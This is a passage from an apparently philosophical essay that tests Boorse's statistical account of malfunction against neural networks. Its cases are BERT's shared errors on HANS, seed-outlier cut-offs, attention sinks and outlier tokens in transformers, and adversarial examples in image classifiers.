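The location reply partly works here. Each copy got roughly 1,570 of the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI test wrong. All hundred copies failed on the same 526, which make up about a third of each copy's mistakes. The rest fall on pairs that at least one other copy got right. If an engineer treats each pair as Boorse treats each tooth, a wrong answer is abnormal wherever most copies are right. Every copy can therefore have some abnormal errors although its overall score is typical. The reply does not make the 526 shared errors abnormal, or the errors on passives, where every copy fails in the same place.

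McCoy and colleagues point out that the answer key is arguably wrong for a few of the 526 pairs on which every copy disagrees with it. In one, the hypothesis attributes a statistic to a report that the premise never mentions, but the official answer is still "implied". A person has to read each pair to find out whether the copies or the key are wrong.

The environment clause is harder to apply, because a network has no inborn nature to contrast with outside influences. The best evidence suggests that the failure on HANS came largely from the training data. Other research had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8 per cent, and retrained BERT, it did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. If training data count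 as an environmental agent, the original failure is a malfunction under the clause. But by the same reasoning, a model trained only on English would be malfunctioning because it could not read Finnish. The lack of any untaught skill would then be a defect, and the theory would lose its distinction between defects and limits.

Hausman's idea that a healthy state is one that is easy to attain fits the evidence better. A modest addition to the training data removed most of the fault, so a better state was clearly attainable. However, the retrained models may have learned the templates more than the grammar. To check this, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing kinds well but failed completely on others, apparently because it had learned new crude rules, such as that a hypothesis never follows from a passive premise.

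Including older designs in the comparison does not help either, since those that the researchers tested alongside BERT did at least as badly on most of HANS. The verdict does change if later models are included. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, a 2022 report on a model with 530 billion weights, gives a HANS score of 51.6 per cent with no worked examples in the prompt and 73.2 per cent with several. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in six models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

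Even so, small models still have the weakness. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model scores 52.3 per cent on HANS, hardly better than always giving the same answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training on MNLI still averages only 9.5 per cent on the pairs where the shared-word rule goes wrong. A BERT copy from 2019, with its weights unchanged, would therefore be normal among newly trained BERTs but probably defective among the largest current models.

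### Two kinds of copy

The hundred copies may not form a single kind. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares the five best with the five worst on pairs of sentences that share words but where the second does not follow from the first. The method is to move the weights in small steps from those of one copy to those of another and test the network at each step. The intermediate networks work well between two poor copies but tend to work badly between a poor copy and a good one, which suggests that the poor and good copies have settled on different solutions.

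Boorse's theory allows for types within a population. Human blood comes in several groups, and he counts each of them as typical. A version of such a trait is a disease only if it pushes some function far below the population average. The copies that rely on shared words are numerous enough to lower the average, so they don't fall far below it. An engineer could instead judge each type only against its own members, but then the poor copies would be normal by definition. The theory gives a more sensible result only if the good copies set the standard, and it provides no statistical reason for choosing them.

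### How researchers look for bad seeds

Researchers already use a cut-off of two standard deviations to find training runs that have gone wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes one example. The work uses Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and many public checkpoints. The researchers trained five of the smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, from scratch with nine new seeds each. With the original run, that made ten runs of each size.

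For each of four multiple-choice tests, they counted a run as an outlier if its final checkpoint scored more than two standard deviations above or below the average of the ten seeds of that size. The only outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. These were also the only runs in which the training loss suddenly shot up, so both had been unstable.

The comparison would miss a weakness shared by all ten seeds, because it first subtracts their average. A run that scores two points below the average gets the same result whether that average is 25 or 95 per cent. The researchers also left four tests out of the search because all the models did no better than guessing on them. This was reasonable, since differences between guesses are mostly noise, but it excluded the tests on which all the runs were weak. A second method, which follows statistics of the weights through training, picked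 out the same two seeds, but it also begins by standardising across seeds.

Van der Wal and colleagues did find one fault common to the smaller models. In every size except the largest, accuracy on the tests fell at some point between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and it fell most in the smallest models. They detected the drop because they also compared checkpoints with earlier ones from the same runs.

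### How many members a cut-off can flag

These results follow partly from arithmetic, because each way of setting a cut-off from a population limits the share of that population that can fall below it, however badly the members work.

A cut-off at a given percentile flags at most that percentage of a population, so a cut-off at or below the median flags at most half. Hausman therefore needs other standards for diseases that most people have.

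For a cut-off that is k standard deviations below the mean, the limit is 1/(1 + k²). This is Cantelli's inequality, the source of the limit of one member in five for Kraemer's two standard deviations. The proof is short. Suppose that a fraction p of the members are at least k standard deviations below the mean. The others have to balance them, so on average they must be at least pk/(1 − p) standard deviations above it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1 when distances are in standard deviations. The two groups together contribute at least

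pk² + (1 − p) × (pk/(1 − p))² = k²p/(1 − p).

This cannot be more than 1, so p cannot be more than 1/(1 + k²). The limit is 50 per cent for one standard deviation and 10 per cent for three.

Copies that fail pull the mean down and widen the spread. Both effects lower the cut-off, so a few more failures can stop the rule from flagging any of them. If 19 of a hundred copies score 0.10 and the rest score 0.90, the cut-off two standard deviations below the mean is 0.12, and the rule flags all 19. If two more copies drop to 0.10, the cut-off falls to 0.08 and the rule flags none of the 21. In a group of ten, like the Pythia runs of one size, three equally bad runs among seven equally good ones would each be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and all three would pass.

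The inequality also limits how many of the BERT copies can have scored far above the mean on subject-object swaps. A score of 50 per cent is 31 points, or about 1.8 standard deviations, above the mean of 19, so no more than about a quarter of the copies can have done that well. At least three-quarters therefore did worse than a coin toss, and the rule flags none of them.

The last kind of cut-off is a fixed distance below the mean. Suppose that efficiency runs from 0 to 1, the mean is m, and a member malfunctions if it scores at least d less than m. The members fall short of a perfect score by 1 − m on average, and each malfunctioning member falls short by at least 1 − m + d. If a fraction p malfunction, they alone contribute p(1 − m + d) to the average shortfall, so p can be at most

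(1 − m)/(1 − m + d).

If the mean score is 0.6 and malfunction means scoring at least 0.2 below it, at most two-thirds of the population can malfunction. This happens when two-thirds score 0.4 and the rest score perfectly. Most members can therefore malfunction if a minority do far better, but not all of them can, because they cannot all be below their own average. The scores do not determine how large a shortfall matters. Schwartz's appeal to consequences is one way to decide this.

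### When only a few copies work

An invented example shows how the cut-offs behave when a flaw is nearly universal. Of a hundred copies, 97 score 0.05 on some task and three score 0.65. The mean is 0.068 and the standard deviation is 0.102, so a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean is about −0.14 and flags no copies. No copy scores below the median or the fifth percentile, since both are 0.05. A cut-off 0.01 below the mean would flag all 97 failing copies, but one 0.02 below would flag none, and no one would have a reason to choose 0.01 without already knowing which copies were bad.

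A two-sided test, which looks for unusual scores in either direction, flags only the three copies that can do the task, because their score of 0.65 is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. It passes the 97 that cannot. Boorse's definition does not flag the three, because it counts efficiency "within or above" the central range as normal, but it also passes the 97. Two-sided tests are still useful, since a surprisingly high score can be a sign that the test questions leaked into the training data. However, an engineer who discards outliers without investigating them would throw away the best evidence that the other copies have a fault.

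Yang and Park (2026) trained a real population much like this one for *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. Its 278 small networks differed only in seed, and they were trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only under code names, so a network had to learn the map from the statements. Yang and Park then trained each network briefly on a new task, giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in a training question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the final test mixed the two groups.

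The networks' losses at the end of the first stage were within a band of 5 per cent. On mixed questions, the share of answers within 10 degrees of the truth ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Three networks scored at least 0.40, twelve more at least 0.30, and another 47 between 0.205 and 0.30. The remaining 216, or 78 per cent, scored lower. Networks that failed on mixed questions did as well as the others on questions like those in training, where the median accuracy was 0.89.

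By Cantelli's inequality, a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean could flag at most 55 of the 278 networks, so at least 161 of the 216 poor ones would pass. A cut-off at the median could flag at most 139. Yang and Park graded the networks by fixed scores, so they could call most of the population "bad".

They also took one of the three best networks and trained two poor ones to match its internal representation of the cities, which is the pattern of activity inside the network when it processes a city's name. After the brief training on angles, the two poor networks scored 0.28 and 0.27 on mixed questions, where ordinary training had left them at the bottom of the range. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead did not help. The poor networks could have scored higher all along, but they could show this only because a few seeds had happened to produce a good network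 to copy.

In a separate version of the setup, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout training, and the average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, the score stayed at 0.17. The gain from the true coordinates would have shown that the networks could do better even if all 278 had failed.

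## Attention sinks and outlier tokens in transformers

McCoy and colleagues could mark each BERT copy's answers right or wrong because there is a correct answer to whether one sentence follows from another. There are no such correct answers for the parts inside a network, so an engineer who finds something odd there has to decide whether it is a fault. The easiest check is whether other networks have it too.

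Two patterns that look like faults at first sight appear in most large transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models and many image models. In language models, many attention heads put most of their attention on the first word of the text, whatever that word is. Image models divide a picture into patches and represent a few of them with far larger numbers than the rest.

### How attention works

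A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Attention heads move information between these lists. For each token, a head scores the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into weights, and adds up what the tokens contribute in proportion to their weights. A formula called the softmax produces the weights. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the weight of token j is

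exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Attention weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head cannot ignore everything. If a thousand tokens have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.001 and the head returns an average of the whole text. If the first token scores 9 points higher than the others, it gets 89 per cent of the weight and the other 999 share the rest. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available to every token.

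### Where the oddities occur

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, used the term attention sink for a token that receives a large share of attention although it has little bearing on the prediction. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By that measure, 77 per cent of heads have a sink in GPT2-XL, 92 per cent in the smallest Llama 2 and 99 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most heads still have a sink when the text is a string of random tokens, so the first token's meaning has little to do with whether a sink forms. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, has sinks.

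Sinks develop during training. When Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million weights for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more pronounced later. The sinks disappeared when they reduced the amount of training data. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found almost none in models trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

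In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied outlier tokens in image models, mainly in DINOv2, a family trained on unlabelled images. They measured each patch by its norm, the overall size of the list of numbers that represents it. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches have a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent are above 150. These outliers emerge around layer 15 of 40, appear only after a third of training, and occur only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tend to fall on plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in two other families, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but not in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

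Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of this work and also found outliers in small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so size alone does not explain them. The cause is still unknown. To compare outliers with other patches, they counted the patches with the top 2 per cent of norms in each model as outliers. By this rule even the smallest DINOv2 has outliers, although it has no real ones. They had to look at each model's norms, and at maps of them, to tell whether it really had outliers.

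### Why being common settles nothing

The statistical criterion classifies a Llama 3 head with an attention sink as normal because 99 per cent of the heads around it also have one. It would do so even if sinks served no useful purpose.

The opposite inference is no safer. Barbero and colleagues reason that sinks must provide an important mechanism because they are widespread and training produces them without anyone designing them in. But the shared-word rule in the BERT copies was also common and arose in training without being designed in, and it gave wrong answers. Barbero and colleagues have better evidence from looking at what sinks do.

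Boorse's location reply explains why outlier tokens are abnormal, but it doesn't work for attention sinks. Outliers affect only about one patch in fifty and fall in different places in different images, so an outlier is abnormal for its location even if every image has some, much like tooth decay. Sinks fall on the first token every time, so they are statistically normal there.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a patch's position in the picture from its embedding. The classifiers were right for 42 per cent of normal patches and 23 per cent of outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels, but much better for classifying the whole picture. On a test of aircraft types, a classifier given a single outlier was right 79 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for a normal patch. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative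 patches to store information about the whole picture, which they call "not bad in itself". An outlier patch is defective as a record of its own part of the picture but works well as a store of information about the whole.

Even that description does not hold for every design. PVT-b2 is an image transformer that processes pictures at several scales. Baxevanakis and colleagues could read a patch's position perfectly from its high-norm patches, but only 38 per cent of the time from the rest. The high-norm patches were also worse for identifying the picture. These patches therefore make no typical contribution across image transformers that Boorse could call their function.

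### What sinks do

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a network from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information from many tokens, and after many layers the vectors for different tokens can become so alike that the network loses the differences between them. A sink limits this mixing because the first token contributes very little, so a head that gives it most of the weight adds little to the other tokens.

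For example, one attention head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens every text. The researchers also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt and traced the effect through the network. The change disturbed the other tokens much more when the prompt lacked the opening marker.

If this account is right, models trained on longer passages should have more sinks, and Barbero and colleagues found that they do. Larger models should also have more, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the Llama 3.1 family, with a stricter threshold of 80 per cent of attention, 46 per cent of heads have sinks in the model with 8 billion weights, 73 per cent in the 70 billion model and 78 per cent in the 405 billion model. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five families and found a clear increase only in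 Pythia.

### Taking the part away

A more direct test is to remove the sink and measure the effect. Xiao and colleagues did this while looking for an efficient way to process very long texts. One method keeps only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, so it eventually discards the first token. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. With this method, the perplexity of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 was 5,158, which means that the model had stopped working. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, at 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their content.

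Other models depended on their first tokens much less. With a memory of 2,048 tokens, discarding the first four raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12 to 18, but MPT-7B's from 15 to 460. Dependence also varies with training. When Barbero and colleagues removed the opening marker from a model trained with it always first, the model's sinks vanished and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker performed no worse without it, because it formed its sinks on whatever token came first.

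These experiments show that a trained network relies on its sinks, but not that a network needs them. To test whether sinks are necessary, researchers have to train networks that never form them.

Gu and colleagues did this by replacing the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so that the weights need not add up to one. In models with a billion weights, the share of heads with sinks fell from 45 to 2 per cent, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. When they instead kept the softmax and gave each head a dummy entry that contributed nothing, the sink moved from the first token to the dummy, and performance stayed the same. So the sink's function is to absorb surplus attention, and the first token serves as the sink only when nothing else is available. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims in its title to prove that a softmax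 makes sinks unavoidable, which would fit these results if the proof covers dummy entries too.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to attention heads, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that can shrink a head's output. This gives heads a different way to contribute almost nothing. The table shows four versions of a model with 15 billion weights.

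| Version | Attention on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7 | 6.03 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8 | 5.76 |
| The same gates for all heads | 30.1 | 5.80 |
| Gates that can at most halve the output | 45.1 | 5.90 |

The model with separate gates has almost no sinks and predicts text best. But the shared gates achieve about 85 per cent of its improvement in perplexity with 30 per cent of attention still on the first token, and the halving gates achieve nearly half of the improvement with the sinks almost intact. Most of the gain must therefore come from an effect of the gates other than reducing sinks. Qiu and colleagues point out that a gate also makes the head's calculation more flexible.

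Sinks seem to do more harm when a model reads text longer than any it was trained on. On a long-document test, the models with and without gates scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, the length of the longest passages in their training. After an adjustment that let both read 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 59 and the ungated model 32. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, though they offer no rigorous explanation.

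Other results are mixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also eliminated sinks with gates, with little increase in perplexity, in models with 7 billion weights. In the small pilot study *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate reduced the sinks by only 17 per cent, which was within the variation between seeds. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks completely made models consistently worse, but weakening them moderately made models better. A likely reason for the disagreement is that a gate gives an attention head another way to stay idle, whereas suppressing the sink does not.

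On this evidence, an ordinary sink is not a malfunction. It does a job that the softmax creates, and networks without sinks do that job by other means, about equally well at ordinary lengths. But a part that has a job can still fail at it. Gu and colleagues gave models a text made of one token repeated many times. In Llama and Mistral models, every copy took on the unusually large activations that normally mark the first token, and attention was spread across the copies. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the large activations of both the first token and the repeated tokens to the same few neurons. If the function of those neurons is to mark the first token, they malfunction on such texts in every model of this design, so comparing Llama models with one another would not reveal the malfunction.

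### Registers

The equivalent of the dummy entry for outlier patches is a register, a blank extra token that the model can use for storage and discards at the end. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with four registers, the outliers disappeared.

The benefit of the change depended on the task. DINOv2's image classification accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found gains of about the same size in all four DINOv2 models they tested. On one standard set of photographs, DINOv2's score for finding objects without labels, using a method that relies on clean patches, rose from 35 to 55. OpenCLIP's score fell slightly, from 39 to 37, although the change had removed its outliers too.

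Outlier tokens do little harm when DINOv2 is used only to classify images. When it is used to locate objects, they are a fault no matter how many models have them, and adding four blank tokens is enough to fix it. Hausman wanted a standard other than the median for cases like this, where a much better state is easy to reach.

Researchers are less sure what the registers hold. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers' contents to the usual summary of an image did not make labelling more accurate. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) suggests that their main role may be to hold large activations. Replacing a part can improve a network's performance and still leave it unclear exactly what the part did.

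### Earlier checkpoints and older models

The longer-window reply seems well suited to networks, because developers keep old checkpoints and old models, and some of these lack the oddities.

If an engineer judged a finished language model against evenly spaced checkpoints from its whole training run, sinks would still count as normal in the run by Gu and colleagues, where they were present for at least nine-tenths of training. In the same comparison for the largest DINOv2, a third of the checkpoints would have no outliers. But the checkpoints without sinks or outliers come from early in training, so their absence may reflect immaturity rather than health.

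When Sun and colleagues trained a model with too low a learning rate, or with other poor settings, it predicted text worse and fewer of its heads had sinks. Doubling the training data improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the share of heads with sinks from 46 to 63 per cent. Among networks of one design, a shortage of sinks can therefore be a useful warning that training went badly. It is only a symptom, though, since changing another component of the network raised the share to 69 per cent without changing perplexity, and the gated models predicted text about as well with no sinks.

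Van der Wal and colleagues found the drop in accuracy in small Pythia models by comparing them with earlier checkpoints. This worked because the tests had right answers, so the earlier checkpoints were clearly better. Comparing a checkpoint without attention sinks to a later one that has them reveals a difference, but does not show which of the two is working properly.

Whether sinks or outliers count as typical also depends on which generations of models the engineer includes and how many models represent each. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers had described attention sinks in BERT by 2019 under other names, so including earlier transformers does not add a generation of language models free of sinks. The language models without them are mostly newer experiments. Among image models, by contrast, the older DINO has no outliers, the large DINOv2 models do, and the newer *ViT-5* (2026)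 includes four registers as standard.

Darcet and colleagues compared a medium-sized DINO with the largest DINOv2, but the medium-sized DINOv2 has no outliers either, so the contrast between the two families is less clear than it looks. DINO was still a valuable clue, because it had worked well for finding objects while DINOv2 did surprisingly badly, and this led the researchers to look inside the models. But they also describe DINO as the exception among modern image transformers, so a rule based on what is typical would have classed it as abnormal.

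## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Attention sinks and outlier tokens are oddities inside a network that may still give good answers, whereas an adversarial example makes a network give a wrong one. It is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "ship", now puts in the wrong class. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

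Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy much less than changes designed to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. When the researchers instead made slight changes designed to fool a classifier, it labelled none of the digits correctly.

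### One weakness in many networks

Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples, and found one for every picture they tried on every network they studied. Networks with different numbers of layers, and networks trained on separate halves of the data, mislabelled many of the same images, although the researchers had expected each alteration to be specific to one training run.

In a comparison of six digit classifiers, images altered to fool one classifier caused errors in another between 2 and 87 per cent of the time. The rates were highest between very simple classifiers. Between the two networks with several layers, the rates were 7 and 20 per cent, depending on which network the researchers had targeted. Random noise stronger than the alterations caused no errors in either network, and noise about five times as strong caused errors at most 5 per cent of the time, so the two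 networks seem to have shared a weakness.

Later work extended the finding to larger networks and photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that an image altered to fool one large network often fooled others. Earlier methods almost never made the other networks give the specific wrong label the attacker had chosen, but the researchers' own methods often did. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single small changes that can be added to almost any photograph, and reports very high error rates on every network tested.

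Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the design of the networks. Much of a network's computation is adding up weighted numbers, and a picture has so many pixels that shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the total. They compared the networks to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on ordinary pictures but not on unusual ones.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

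Developers have made classifiers more resistant, mostly by including altered images in the training data. *RobustBench* is a public ranking of such classifiers. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly after four standard automated attacks have altered them within a fixed limit. On most of its tests, the attacks may change each pixel by at most 4 or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The scores are upper limits, because a different attack might succeed where these four fail.

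*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 classifiers on the ranking with classifiers that had no special training. The entries for the main CIFAR-10 test go up to 2024.

| Test pictures | Resistant classifiers | Their mean ordinary accuracy | Their mean robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best classifier without special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
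| CIFAR-10, with a weaker kind of change | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, a hundred classes) | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, a thousand classes) | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 |

The most resistant classifier on the main CIFAR-10 test correctly labels 93.6 per cent of normal pictures and 75.3 per cent of altered ones. An attacker can therefore turn a correct label into a wrong one for about 18 of every 100 pictures.

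Resistance also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary classifiers have better designs, so Bunzel compared each resistant classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The resistant ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on the main CIFAR-10 test and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 pairs had only similar designs, but the pairs with the same design showed almost the same gap, 7.9 points.

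### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of networks' vulnerability comes from patterns they are right to use, at least if the aim is to label normal pictures correctly. Many researchers had assumed that networks are vulnerable because they pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and that better training would fix this.

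A feature here is any number f(x) that a network could compute from a picture x. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over real pictures is above zero, meaning that f tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

For example, suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.1. A feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs is robust, because the attacker can lower a cat's value only to 0.9. A feature that equals 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs separates unaltered pictures just as well, but the attacker can lower a cat's value to −0.05, the same as a dog's. Ordinary training rewards both features for being useful, with no extra reward for the first being robust.

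To test whether real photographs contain useful features that are not robust, the researchers carried out the following steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training picture a new label. In one version they drew the label at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which, for instance, every dog might become a cat.
3. They altered each picture imperceptibly so that the classifier gave it the new label.
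4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures with the new labels, and tested it on normal pictures with the true labels.

Nearly all of the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. Classifiers trained on it still got 63.3 per cent of normal pictures right in the random version and 43.7 per cent in the fixed-rule version, against 95.3 per cent with normal training. A classifier that learned from the set what a person would learn should have done no better than guessing in the random version, or 10 per cent with ten classes, and even worse in the fixed-rule version, because it would have learned to call dogs cats. On a cut-down version of ImageNet, the new classifiers got 87.9 and 64.4 per cent right, against 96.6 per cent with normal training.

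The new classifiers must have learned from the alterations, since only the alterations connected the pictures to their labels in a way that carried over to normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations contain patterns that go with the classes but that people cannot see. This would also explain why one image fools many networks, because networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. To check this, they trained networks of five other designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

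"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls adversarial vulnerability a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since people want a classifier to ignore changes that people cannot see. Networks typically respond to such invisible patterns, and doing so helps them label normal pictures, so on a statistical account the response has a function relative to ordinary accuracy. This does not settle whether a classifier malfunctions when the goal is to give the right label whatever an attacker does.

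### Some adversarial examples are bugs

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond and published six comments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) summarises them. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reprogrammed the mislabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. Eric Wallace got a similar effect by training on a network's ordinary mistakes, so learning from wrong labels does not depend on adversarial examples. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw the invisible patterns as one case of the wider problem of networks relying on superficial correlations. The shared-word rule in the BERT copies is another case.

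Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations had also introduced faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier that could use only robust features scored 23.5 per cent on normal pictures after training on the random version, so such traces may explain some of the 63.3 per cent. After training on the fixed-rule version it scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. The original score for the fixed-rule version is therefore the better evidence, although it is the lower of the two.

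Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit faults peculiar to one network. Standard adversarial examples for a network trained on CIFAR-10 got the same wrong label from a freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran produced others that fooled the first network almost as reliably but transferred to the second only 0.8 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these, the resulting classifier labelled only 2.5 per cent of normal pictures correctly. He also objected that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is so broad that every set of pictures has some.

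In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from bugs, but claimed that removing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use the fragile patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples caused by bugs from those caused by fragile patterns, and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots in one particular set of weights.

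Boorse's location reply has different results for the two kinds of adversarial example. If an engineer treats each altered picture as a separate location, as Boorse treats each tooth, then Nakkiran's special examples are like tooth decay. Every network probably has such blind spots, but they fall on different pictures in different networks, so each one is abnormal where it occurs. On many of the standard examples, however, most networks make the same mistake, so the mistake is typical there.

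A mistake that many networks share can still be a bug, because a common cause can produce the same fault in all of them. The hundred BERT copies failed on the same sentences because they had learned from the same flawed data. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bug by chance. This can make a shared mistake look like something other than a bug, but it is better taken as a good reason to look for a common cause.

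### Buckner on artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks there is a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It is not noise, because it carries information about where the light was, but the lens produces it as much as the scene does. If the invisible patterns are like lens flares, they could help a network label pictures without being properties of dogs or cats that science should care about.

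Buckner does not claim that adversarial examples are artefacts. Networks may pick up real patterns that people miss, just as some birds with a fourth kind of colour receptor respond to real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot see. This matters in fields such as protein folding, where a network may predict well by using patterns that no scientist understands.

Deciding between the two possibilities is hard, partly because what counts as an artefact depends on people's purposes. Engineers often define artefacts as "unintended" or "undesired" effects of processing. J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so they were not artefacts by that definition. This definition is close to a specification standard, since the same flare is a fault in one film and part of the design in another.

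Buckner therefore wants a theory of which kinds of artefact deep networks produce and what causes them. Researchers already have such an explanation for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators leave in their pictures. They traced the patterns to the way the networks enlarge an image, and could then reduce them. With a similar account of the invisible patterns, engineers would know which design choices produce them.

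Buckner's second proposal is triangulation, or studying the same data with many different methods and trusting a pattern more if it keeps appearing. The common-malfunction objection applies here too, because triangulation will make an artefact look real if every method produces it. Ilyas and colleagues found the invisible patterns with several network designs, but these were all deep networks learning from the same photographs. Buckner recognises part of this problem, noting that researchers need to know what causes a pattern before they can know which aspects of the method to vary.

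Buckner's last test is to intervene. If changing an obscure pattern in a protein predictably changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably real. This test does not depend on how many networks find the pattern, so it could expose an artefact that all of them share.

### Training data as an environment

Boorse's environment clause, which counts a limitation as disease if outside agents caused it, seems to fit adversarial examples well. Ilyas and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist attacks to rewrite the CIFAR-10 pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features that classifier used still correlated with the labels. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way did well on normal pictures and resisted attacks fairly well. As a control, they rewrote the pictures using an ordinary classifier instead, and networks trained on those were accurate but had almost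 no resistance. The training method was the same both times, so the data made the difference. If training data are an outside agent, the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers is a malfunction even though nearly all of them have it.

But the data also produced everything the network can do. Before training, its weights are random and it cannot tell a dog from a ship. Lungs develop and breathe without smoke, so Boorse can describe how they work without mentioning it. Nobody can describe how a trained classifier works without mentioning its data, because it would not work without them. The clause applies only where the environment has limited an ability, and an untrained network has no ability to limit.

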